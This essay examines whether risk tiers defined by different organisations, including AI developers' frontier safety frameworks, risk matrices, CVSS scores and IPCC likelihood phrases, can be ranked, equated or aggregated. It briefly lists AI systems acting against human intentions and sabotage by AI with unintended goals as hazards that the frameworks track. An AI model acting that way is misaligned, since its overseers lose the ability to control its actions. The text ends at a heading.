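# Can independently defined risk tiers be compared across organisations?

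## What a risk tier is and what it means to compare two of them

A risk tier is one of an ordered set of categories into which an organisation sorts risks, or the systems that create them. Hospitals, banks, regulators and AI developers all use tiers, often with names such as "Low", "High" and "Critical". Each tier usually requires a particular action. For example, a "High" risk might have to be reported to the board, while a "Critical" one might require work to stop. Most organisations define their own tiers, which becomes a problem only when someone has to compare ratings from different organisations.

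Suppose the pharmacy and the IT department of one hospital each report a "High" risk, and the board can pay to fix only one of them this year. The pharmacy uses "High" for any hazard likely to injure more than ten patients a year with current precautions in place. The IT department uses "High" for any fault that could stop the records system for four hours if there were no backup system. Even though both departments followed their own rules correctly, the board cannot tell from the labels which problem is worse, or whether they are about equally bad. A government official who reads that two AI companies have each rated a new model "High" has the same problem, and is less likely to be able to bring the people involved together to discuss it.

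### The parts of a tier

A tier has eight parts, and a difference in any of them can change which cases fall into it. The hazard covered is the kind of harm in scope, such as medication errors or cyberattacks. The quantity judged is what the organisation estimates about that hazard, such as deaths per year, economic loss, or an AI model's skill at a dangerous task. The cut point is the value of that quantity that separates one tier from the next. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of UK nuclear regulators, who use two cut points to make three tiers. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

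Two organisations can both use the word "catastrophic" but set different cut points for it, or none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives two government definitions in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The UK's National Risk Register starts the category at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. FEMA, the US emergency agency, refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption, with no number. An accident that killed 1,500 people would be catastrophic under the UK definition, but someone would have to judge whether it met FEMA's.

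The baseline is the state of affairs against which an organisation measures an increase in risk. It matters a great deal for AI because developers commonly ask how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm (they call this uplift), and the answer depends on what the person already had. A developer can fix the baseline at a date, as Anthropic did with 2023 for its assessments of risk before safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta and Microsoft instead measured what a model adds to the tools now available, including other companies' models. If a model comes out a year after a rival released an equally capable one, its uplift may be large against the 2023 baseline and close to zero against the current one, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different tiers.

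An organisation must also decide whether to count its safeguards when it assigns a tier. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards "inherent" and the risk after them "residual". Google DeepMind assesses inherent risk before it turns to mitigation, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI and Meta have both used the tier "High", but on different bases. As the Frontier Model Forum described their policies in June 2025, OpenAI's thresholds concerned capabilities that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards, whereas Meta rated a model's risk under the planned release condition, such as release to internal users only, to a limited group, or to anyone who downloads the weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). A dangerous model with strong safeguards could therefore be "High" under OpenAI's policy and "Moderate" under Meta's.

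The measuring procedure covers how an organisation arrives at its estimate. For an AI model, it includes the test setup, meaning the software, tools, computing budget and scoring rule used to evaluate it. In 2023, the UK's technology department proposed that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold, a sensible standard that Pistillo (2025) quotes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats this standard for evaluators with the same resources. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects criticisms that developers' definitions are too loose to meet it. Anthropic more or less concedes this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), writing that one actor's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

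Organisations can also differ in how they treat uncertain cases. One waits for proof before it moves a case up a tier, while another moves the case up until someone shows that it belongs lower. OpenAI at first judged only that its model Astra might reach the company's top tier for cybersecurity. After further evaluations it placed the model there, as it announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026. During such an interval, a company that moves uncertain cases up and a company that waits for proof would label the same model differently.

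The last part of a tier is the response it triggers, such as an extra review, tighter security or a halt. The response affects people inside the organisation most, and it can influence how they apply the other parts, since a burdensome response gives staff a reason to find that a risk falls just short of the cut point. Koessler and colleagues warn of this incentive for numerical risk limits, where a company can avoid the response by producing an artificially low estimate.

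### Four questions inside "comparable"

Someone who asks whether two tiers are comparable may want to know any of four things, and the answers can come apart.

One way to compare two tiers is to rank them, which means deciding whether one organisation faces a greater risk than the other. The hazards can differ. A ministry can rank floods against epidemics by expected deaths, for example. But ranking requires a common quantity, and tiers whose ranges on that quantity do not overlap. If one agency's "High" runs from 10 to 100 deaths a year and another's from 1,000 to 10,000, every case in the second tier is worse than every case in the first. If the second agency's "High" runs from 50 to 500 instead, the labels no longer show which case is worse, because a case with 60 deaths a year fits both.

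Tiers stated in different units can still be ranked if someone can convert between the units. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The nuclear limits, by contrast, are per plant-year. If every such aviation failure is fatal, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year on aircraft that just meet the limit runs an annual risk of death of 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. That is below the level that the nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. This ranking depends on the assumptions about hours flown and deaths per failure.

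Equivalence is a stricter standard, which two tiers meet if each organisation would put the same cases in its tier as the other does. Almost everything about the tiers has to agree, including both the upper and lower cut points. The most direct test is to give both organisations the same cases to classify. Even if the tiers match perfectly, two risks in them may not be equal, because cases in a tier that runs from 10 to 100 deaths can differ tenfold.

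A board or a regulator may instead want aggregation, a single total or overall rating drawn from several units. Labels cannot provide this because they form an ordinal scale, which gives order but not distance. Amounts such as expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of success and the harm per success, can be added. For example, 3 expected deaths a year from one hazard and 5 from another make 8, whether or not the hazards have a common cause. But adding up the harm from separate AI models double-counts it when the same attacker could use any of them. Two models might each add 4 expected deaths if released alone, but still only 4 if both are released, because the attacker gains nothing from having the second. Measuring each new model against everything already on the market avoids the double count, but then the total can grow unnoticed, which the Frontier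 Model Forum calls "risk creep". If each developer set a limit of 5 additional expected deaths per release, ten successive releases that added 4 each would add 40 in total without any developer exceeding its limit.

The remaining question is whether two tiers trigger equally strong safeguards. An outsider can sometimes answer this even when they can't answer the other three. For example, outsiders can compare protections against the theft of model weights because developers cite the same scale of security levels, from the US research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to somewhat above RAND's Level 2, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 for the whole industry once models can stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. An outsider can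 see that Level 4 is stricter without knowing which company's models are more dangerous. However, Level 4 is only a recommendation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that Anthropic no longer lists this level of security among the things it will do regardless of its competitors.

| Question | What the two tiers must have in common | What may differ |
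|---|---|---|
| Ranking: is one risk greater than the other? | Quantity judged (or a known conversion), baseline, treatment of safeguards, rule for uncertain cases, measuring procedures that agree closely; ranges that do not overlap | Hazard, cut points, response |
| Equivalence: would both organisations put the same cases in the tier? | Every part except the response | Response |
| Aggregation: do the ratings add up to a total? | The same parts as for ranking, with amounts in one unit over one period in place of labels, and no harm counted twice | Hazard, cut points, response |
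| Safeguard strength: do the tiers trigger equally strong protection? | Hazard, release condition and a shared yardstick for the response | Quantity judged, cut points, baseline, treatment of safeguards, measuring procedure, rule for uncertain cases |

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

AI developers set out their tiers in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which AI capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. These frameworks cover only the most severe harms, chiefly those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions. The developer names a condition in advance, tests its models for it and, if a model meets it, adds safeguards or holds the model back. The Frontier Model Forum dates the practice to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published the first versions of their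 frameworks and METR, a research organisation, published a primer on the idea.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced. By February 2025, the UK government had added more signatories to the list. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it had chosen them, and publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A few companies were already doing this before the Seoul summit. In the extreme, a signatory would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, though some developers now also have legal duties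 to publish such policies.

The end of the Seoul text allows a company to define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or other relevant factors. The signatories agreed to take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and to respect relevant international agreements. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. None of this requires two companies to put their cut points in the same place, or even to judge the same quantity. The governments at the summit wanted more uniformity, and in a separate statement 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. This was the first such agreement, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies went ahead with their own thresholds,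 and by June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum counted more than a dozen companies that had published frameworks.

The three schemes with the longest record come from the companies that led the first wave. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with unintended goals, and automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and a recommendation to the industry. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced the two tiers in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain fields.

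All three keep changing. Anthropic's policy is in its ninth version (3.4, in force since July 8, 2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun another revision. In its 2023 edition, OpenAI planned to report risk levels both before and after safeguards, and it introduced its two capability tiers only in April 2025. A "High" that OpenAI issued in 2024 therefore belongs to a different scheme from one issued in 2026, and anyone drawing a trend from them first needs to check whether the parts of each rating match.

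### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most of the cut points in these frameworks are capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. A risk threshold is defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, Koessler and colleagues describe a threshold under which the probability that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. You can't tell which kind a threshold is from the name a company gives it. OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues point out that they were capability thresholds, since OpenAI defined them by what models could do.

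Capability is only a proxy for risk. Whether a capable model leads to harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, whether they can get access, and how well the rest of society has prepared. Two developers could correctly report the same capability but face very different risks if one sells access to screened customers and the other offers the weights for download.

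Developers prefer capability thresholds anyway because they can test for them. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum calls them the most common kind of threshold and a compromise. Aviation regulators can set a permitted failure rate because aircraft have a long record and well-understood failure modes, and AI has neither.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company derive its capability thresholds from a limit on risk. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and sets the threshold at the capability where the estimated risk passes the limit. If two companies started from the same limit and did this carefully, their thresholds would be two estimates of the same point, and outsiders could learn something about the companies' risk models from any gap between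 them. In 2024, however, the companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was.

Risk thresholds help with comparison because they use a common unit. A company can count deaths or dollars for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, and set the limit at the same level for both. Capability thresholds chosen without that step may unintentionally sit at different levels of risk for different capabilities. Koessler and colleagues still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds in their decisions, because choosing an acceptable level of risk involves trade-offs that regulators have more standing to make, and because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. That unreliability also makes it hard to compare tiers by their level of risk.

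There is little sign that OpenAI had closed the gap by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for setting a risk tolerance that combines a numerical severity with a numerical probability, because the framework included no probability for any of its specific risks. The framework uses "High" for both biology and cybersecurity, but a reader cannot work out from it whether the two mean the same amount of risk.

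## What ordered categories allow in theory

Psychologists and economists studied how much information ordered categories carry decades before any AI company wrote a safety framework. They concluded that a label gives only an order within its own scheme, unless something ties that scheme to another. The shared label "High" therefore doesn't establish by itself that OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity tiers represent the same amount of risk.

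### Four kinds of scale

In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. Its 19 members still disagreed when they issued their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that the real dispute was over the word "measurement". Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, had helped to design the loudness scale that the committee took as its test case. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and he sorted scales by how far a person can change the numerals without losing information:

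- On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those of football players. Anyone can swap them as long as different things keep different numbers.
- On an ordinal scale, the numbers give an order, as in the scale of hardness of minerals. Anyone can replace them with other numbers in the same order.
- On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and converting between them takes one multiplication and one addition.
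- On a ratio scale, zero also means "none", as it does for length or weight. The only change left is multiplication by a constant, such as 12 to turn feet into inches.

A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true under every change of numbers that the scale permits. For example, "twice as long" is meaningful because it holds in both feet and inches, but "twice as hot" is not, because 20°C is twice 10°C while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

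Risk tiers are ordinal, so which group has the higher average can depend on the numbers assigned to the tiers. Suppose a hospital codes Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3. The surgical ward has one High and two Lows, for an average of 1.67, while the children's ward has three Mediums, for an average of 2. If the hospital recodes High as 10, the tiers stay in the same order, but the surgical ward's average rises to 4, above the children's ward's 2. The median, however, remains Low for the surgical ward and Medium for the children's ward under any coding that keeps the order.

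Stevens was willing to allow averages of ordinal numbers because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. This is a serious problem for tiers whose steps may each be a factor of ten. Some statisticians reject his classification. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use it to design statistical software ignore long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. But even an analyst who is comfortable averaging one hospital's codes relies on them all being based on the same cut points, and can't rely on that when combining codes from two hospitals.

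### Two units, each with its own scale

Suppose two units of a company, A and B, each sort their risks into Low, Medium and High and code the tiers 1, 2 and 3. A's High (3) looks greater than B's Medium (2). But B's scale is ordinal, so B can change its codes to 10, 20 and 30 without altering anything it has claimed about its own risks. After that change, B's Medium is 20 and looks greater than A's High, which is still 3.

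A can replace any code *a* with *f(a)*, and B can replace any code *b* with *g(b)*, where *f* and *g* are any two increasing functions. The statement "*a* is greater than *b*" is meaningful only if *f(a)* is greater than *g(b)* for every choice of *f* and *g*. This condition is never met, because B can always choose a *g* that raises all its codes above A's. "A's High equals B's High" is not meaningful either, because *f* and *g* can give the two Highs different codes. If both units had to use the same function, the comparison would be meaningful, since *a* > *b* guarantees *f(a)* > *f(b)* for any increasing *f*.

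The recoding reflects the fact that B could have put its cut points anywhere, even though "High" has an ordinary meaning in English. B's Medium might start at $1,000 or at $100 million, and its list of tiers would look the same.

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to add up people's wellbeing. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins persuaded many of them that such sums had no scientific basis because "no common denominator of feelings is possible", as Sen (1999) recounts in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. These economists stopped comparing gains between people and kept only each person's own ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow then proved that with three or more options, no method of combining such rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of mild conditions, including that no single person dictates the result and that the social ranking of two options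 depends only on how people rank those two.

Sen's contribution was to ask what happens if people's scales have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces Arrow's impossibility, in this setting, to the lack of any comparison between people. It describes several kinds of comparison, some weaker and some stronger, that each remove the impossibility. These kinds of comparison translate well to risk tiers.

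| What the two units share | What someone can then compare | The parallel for people's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cases within one unit | Each person's own ranking |
| One cut point | The number of cases each unit has above it | Counting the people below a poverty line |
| A whole scale, with every cut point in the same place | Which of two cases is in the higher tier | Judging a society by its worst-off member |
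| A unit of amount, but not a zero point | How much a plan would change the combined total | Choosing the option with the largest sum of wellbeing |
| A unit and a zero point | The units' totals, and the ratio between them | Sums that give extra weight to the worse off |

The distinction between the last two rows matters when units measure losses from different baselines. Suppose A reports only losses above its normal level and B reports all its losses, both in dollars. The board can tell that a plan which cuts A's losses by 2 million and raises B's by 1 million saves the company 1 million, but not which unit loses more. The baselines affect the reported totals but not the changes in them.

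The parallel is limited, because wellbeing may be hard to compare even in principle, at least if it consists of feelings that only the person can experience, whereas others can observe lost money and injured patients. Two units' risks are usually incomparable because of what the units chose to estimate and publish, and they can change those choices. Some other fields have built conversion schemes that supply a shared quantity. For AI, the leading candidate is expected harm.

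### A worked example

Unit A calls a risk "High" if its expected annual losses are above 1 million dollars. Unit B calls a risk "Medium" if its expected annual losses are between 1 and 10 million. Unit A reports three Highs, with expected losses of 1.5, 2 and 3 million. Unit B reports four Mediums, with expected losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 million. Neither unit has any other risk above 1 million.

A board that sees only the labels will probably worry more about A, which has three Highs, than about B, which has none. Scoring the labels doesn't help, because the result depends on the points chosen and the board has no reason to prefer one set to the other. With 3 points for a High and 2 for a Medium, A leads by 9 to 8, but with 5 and 4 points, B leads by 16 to 15. B's expected losses total 20 million, about three times A's 6.5 million, even though its labels are milder. In ten of the twelve possible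 pairings of a High from A with a Medium from B, the Medium is the larger risk.

Now suppose the units publish their cut points but not their estimates. The board learns that A's High and B's Medium both start at 1 million, so it can count the risks above that point. B has four and A has three, which reverses the impression from the labels. A's three risks total more than 3 million, with no upper limit because High is A's top tier. B's four total between 4 and 40 million. These ranges overlap, so the board still can't tell which total is larger. A would need 40 Highs before the board could be certain that A's total was larger.

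Adding a top tier to A's scheme would not settle the comparison either. If A had a "Critical" tier that started at 5 million, its three Highs would total between 3 and 15 million, which still overlaps with B's range. Having more cases does not help, because a hundred risks of between 1 and 10 million each total between 100 million and 1 billion, the same tenfold range as for a single risk.

The board might guess a typical value for each tier. If B's Mediums are spread evenly between 1 and 10 million, they average 5.5 million and the four should total about 22 million. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1 and 3.2 million as between 3.2 and 10 million, the typical Medium is about 3.2 million, and four risks of that size would total about 13 million. A's High tier has no midpoint unless the board assumes how bad A's worst risks could be. Publishing the cut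 points is worthwhile because it gives the board a valid count and rules out some mistakes, but the board needs the estimates themselves to answer the question about totals.

Cut points also have to stay fixed. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives the example of European Union energy labels, which originally ran from A (best) to G (worst). As appliances improved, regulators added A+, A++ and A+++, and later returned the scale to A–G. An "A" from before that change and an "A" from after it are on different scales, although one regulator issued both. Krisper points out that a label in watts would not have had this problem.

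### Risk matrices

Many organisations produce their tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a tier, often shown as green, yellow or red. Organisations commonly choose the ranges of likelihood and severity themselves. According to a summary in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, there is no scientific method for setting these ranges, and many practitioners take them from their own company's documents.

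Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked when a matrix's tiers agree with the order of the underlying risks. He used the usual formula for risk, likelihood multiplied by severity, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions he set, with short proofs of two preliminary results and an informal argument for the main theorem.

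The first condition, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green cell. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose two neighbouring cells both cover severities above 0.5, and the red one covers likelihoods above 0.5 while the green one covers likelihoods below it. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.26 for a red risk with both values at 0.51, but 0.47 for a green risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.95. This happens because lines of equal risk slope diagonally across the grid while the edges of the cells run straight, so some risks on the green side of a shared edge are always larger than some on the red side.

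The same condition rules out red cells in the bottom row and the left-hand column. Likelihoods in the bottom row go down to zero, so even a very severe risk there can be smaller than a risk in the green corner cell. A matrix therefore cannot use only red and green.

The second condition, betweenness, is that a small increase in likelihood and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red. The third, consistent colouring, is that equal risks should get the same colour. No grid can achieve this completely, so Cox required it only for red and green. Together, the three conditions leave only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix with evenly spaced cut points. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the remaining three cells are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one valid colouring, with four red cells in the top right corner. According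 to JPT's summary, most of the papers in one examination of published matrices had coloured them inconsistently.

Even the valid three-by-three matrix puts some risks in the wrong order. A risk with a likelihood of 0.3 and a severity of 0.99 has a product of about 0.30 and is green, while one with both values at 0.35 has a product of about 0.12 and is yellow. The colours guarantee the order of two risks only when one is red and the other is green. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, the chance that a random pair has one of each is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, perhaps less than 10%. Many of the remaining pairs share a tier, and many others are in the right order, although the matrix cannot guarantee it.

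The problem is worse if the more severe risks are also rarer. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has cut points at 0.5, and likelihood and severity always add up to 0.9. If a risk's likelihood and severity are both 0.45, they multiply to about 0.20, and the matrix rates the risk Low because neither value reaches 0.5. If a risk has a severity of 0.8 and a likelihood of 0.1, they multiply to 0.08, but the matrix rates it Medium. Every Medium risk is then smaller than every Low one. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless" because a manager would do better by picking at random.

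Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether this happens with real data. They rated twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 and criteria from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox's argument depends on, but the matrix still put the infections in the right tiers relative to each other. The authors found a "medium" risk that was smaller than a "low" one only after they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. However, risks within the "low" tier differed by a factor of 1,000. This is only a partial test, because the authors assigned the severity scores by judgement. It suggests that reversals are less common than the theory might suggest, and that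 very different risks sharing a tier is the more common problem.

Ordinary matrices can also produce reversals. Krisper retells an example from Cox that uses a US military standard, MIL-STD-882C. One vehicle leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the standard's highest frequency category. The one-ounce leak has negligible severity, so it is rated Medium, while the ten-pound leak is at least marginal, so it is rated High. But at five ounces an hour for 168 hours, the lower-rated leak loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, which is more than five times as much fuel as the higher-rated leak.

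The mistake comes partly from how the assessor counts events. An assessor who treated a whole week of dripping as one event would enter a severity of 52.5 pounds and have no reason to rate it below the ten-pound leak. Two units that use the same standard but count events differently could therefore rate the same leak differently.

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, and several become worse when ratings pass between organisations. In ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, one exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers situations that an average driver meets once a month or more. The standard does not clearly define the boundary between the two levels, so engineers at two carmakers could defend different ratings for the same situation. They also have a financial motive, since moving a borderline case down one level at the top of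 the scale can halve development costs.

### Totals and dependence between risks

Suppose the two units do share a quantity, and the board wants to know how bad a year the whole company could have. Adding up the units' expected losses gives the company's average annual loss, but not the chance of a very bad year.

Suppose the company calls a loss "Unlikely" if its chance in any year is below 5%. Each of two units reports one possible loss of 10 million dollars with a 4% chance, so both losses are Unlikely. The expected total is 0.8 million dollars a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which is above the company's 5% limit for Unlikely. If both units depend on the same data centre and would fail together, the chance of at least one loss is still 4%, but the chance of losing 20 million dollars in one year is also 4%, compared with 0.16% if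 the losses are independent.

Two Unlikely ratings can therefore combine into an Unlikely rating or a worse one, and the ratings don't show which. Krisper notes that tiers are too coarse for an analyst to detect or correct for such correlations. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard for risk assessment techniques as saying of matrix ratings that "risks cannot be aggregated", in the sense that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

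### The case for matrices

Practitioners have good reasons to keep matrices, although critics mostly recommend replacing them with numerical estimates. Talbot (2018) argues that matrices get timely results from a workshop, focus managers on the most serious risks, present complicated data concisely and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts most of the critics' findings, but objects that they test poorly defined matrices without the information that people put into them in practice.

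This defence is convincing for a single team with well-anchored scales. The NHS criteria, for example, define medium severity partly as a hospital stay that is 4 to 15 days longer. In a comment on Eight to Late's post, Glen Alleman said that a crewed spaceflight programme he worked on defined five levels in specific engineering terms for each class of risk, such as the propulsion system. A team that needs only to separate its worst risks from its mildest can rely on a matrix that meets Cox's conditions, because those conditions guarantee that red risks are worse than green ones.

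The guarantee holds only within a single matrix. Suppose A's severity axis runs up to 3 million dollars and B's runs up to 300 million, and both use the one valid three-by-three colouring. A's largest possible red risk is a 100% chance of losing 3 million. For B, a 30% chance of losing 300 million is green because its likelihood is in the bottom row, although its expected loss is 90 million. Both matrices are internally consistent, but B's green risk is thirty times as large as A's largest red one.

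The other advantages also shrink when a rating leaves the team. The board gets only a colour, without the team's discussion. The matrix took little effort because nobody had to estimate any amounts, but the board needs those amounts.

A company could restore the order of red and green by making every unit use the same matrix. But on an evenly spaced axis that runs to 300 million dollars, all of A's risks would fall in the lowest severity column and turn green, so A could no longer use the matrix to set its own priorities. Tenfold steps would cover both units more fairly, but two risks in the same cell could then differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, ten for severity and ten for likelihood. There is a similar tension in the NHS guidance, which asks for a matrix that gives consistent results across staff roles and that each NHS trust can easily adapt to its own needs. The more the trusts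 adapt it, the less comparable their "High" ratings become.

A better compromise is for each unit to keep its own tiers and publish the estimates behind them. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes something close to this for public warnings. Forecasters would still issue warning levels, but they would derive each level from a probability forecast of the severity of the hazard or its impact. Anyone could then check the forecasts against what happened. Units A and B could likewise send the board their estimated losses along with the colours, although the board would still have to ask whether two assessors would have reached the same estimate.

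## What happens when many raters judge the same case

When two organisations give different ratings to different risks, an outsider can't tell whether the risks differ or the raters do. Researchers can separate the two by giving many raters the same case, because any disagreement must then come from the raters or from the scale. They have done this with security analysts, large banks and readers of climate reports. Unlike AI developers, the raters in each of these groups used a common scale.

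### Words with a published definition

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research, gives certain phrases fixed meanings. Its 2007 report defined seven phrases as ranges of probability, and "very likely" meant above 90%.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers do this. In 2009 they had 223 volunteers read sentences from the report, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet. They later ran a similar experiment with 25 groups of people in 24 countries, who read in 17 languages. One sentence stated that heat waves and other extremes would "very likely" become more frequent. Fordham University, where Budescu worked, reported that most readers took this to mean a probability of around 70%, and only a small minority gave a figure above 90%. A 70% probability leaves a 30% chance that the prediction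 fails, at least three times what the IPCC meant. Readers in all the countries tended to place the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

Budescu and his colleagues also printed the numerical range next to each phrase. For the most extreme phrases, this doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the definition. It also helped readers tell the phrases apart. But that share was small to begin with, so most readers may still have given interpretations outside the intended range, even with the range in front of them. Some of these readers may have reported their own beliefs about the climate rather than what they thought the phrases meant. In an American experiment, interpretations varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change.

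The volunteers were members of the public, so their answers are a poor guide to how trained assessors would perform. Trained assessors also usually work from a more detailed scheme than a list of phrases.

### A scoring formula for software flaws

Security analysts rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether the victim has to do something first. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and fixed cut points turn the score into a tier. Medium starts at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. Every organisation that uses a given version of CVSS therefore has the same formula and cut points, and only the answers depend on the analyst.

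In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four flaws each from a set of eight. They focused on three questions that experienced analysts had told them cause arguments. One was where an attack comes from. For a flaw in Google Chrome that an attacker can exploit with a specially made PDF, about 70% of participants answered "network" and 30% "local". Both answers make sense, since the file arrives over the internet but does its damage on the user's computer. The official guidance gives "network" for this flaw and "local" for a similar one in Adobe Acrobat. About 40% of participants chose "network" for the Acrobat flaw.

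Participants had the most trouble with "scope", the question of whether an attack on one component affects resources beyond that component's control. For each of the five flaws the researchers examined on this question, about 60% answered no and 40% answered yes. One participant compared the answers of ten colleagues to "10 coin tosses". This answer alone can change the tier. The Chrome flaw scores 8.8 (High) with the official answers, but 9.6 (Critical) if an analyst changes only the answer on scope.

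A measure of agreement can depend on assumptions about the scale. Wunder and colleagues used a coefficient that treats the possible answers as evenly spaced points, although only their order is defined. For a flaw in a banking app, about 60% of participants chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network", the next answer on the list. The coefficient was 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. For the Chrome flaw, participants split similarly between "network" and "local", but the coefficient was only 0.33 because those answers are two steps apart.

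Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rated two of their original flaws again, mixed in with two new ones. Sixty-eight percent of them gave at least one repeated flaw a different tier. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed tier. Twenty-four went down and 27 went up, so the participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

This inconsistency limits how often two organisations could agree. If each rating involves some chance, two raters picked at random can't be expected to agree with each other more often than a typical rater agrees with their own earlier rating. For the four flaws in the follow-up, raters matched their own earlier ratings about 57% of the time. A regulator who saw two companies disagree on one of these flaws would have little reason to conclude that their policies differ, because one analyst could have produced both ratings.

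Experience with CVSS didn't help. Participants did better if they normally consulted the official documents while rating and if they could correctly answer questions about those documents. Around 30% had never read them. But all the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in the number of correct answers. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the variation comes more from unclear questions and scattered guidance than from the analysts.

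A formula also can't stop an analyst from choosing inputs to get the rating they want. One participant thought the formula overrated a minor weakness, so they deliberately entered that an attacker would need physical access, which brought the rating down to Low. This participant only wanted a sensible result, but an analyst who wanted to avoid a costly response could do the same.

The study probably overstates how much organisations disagree in practice. The researchers picked questions they expected to be contentious, and each participant worked alone from a short description. Participants reported that an average of ten people take part in an evaluation at their work, and more than half said their scores are often or always reviewed. However, inconsistent ratings also occur when flaws aren't all chosen for being contentious. Holm and Afridi had earlier asked raters to score three fixed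 flaws and seven random ones with an older version of CVSS. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of those ratings put the flaw in a different tier from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database.

### Banks rating the same borrowers

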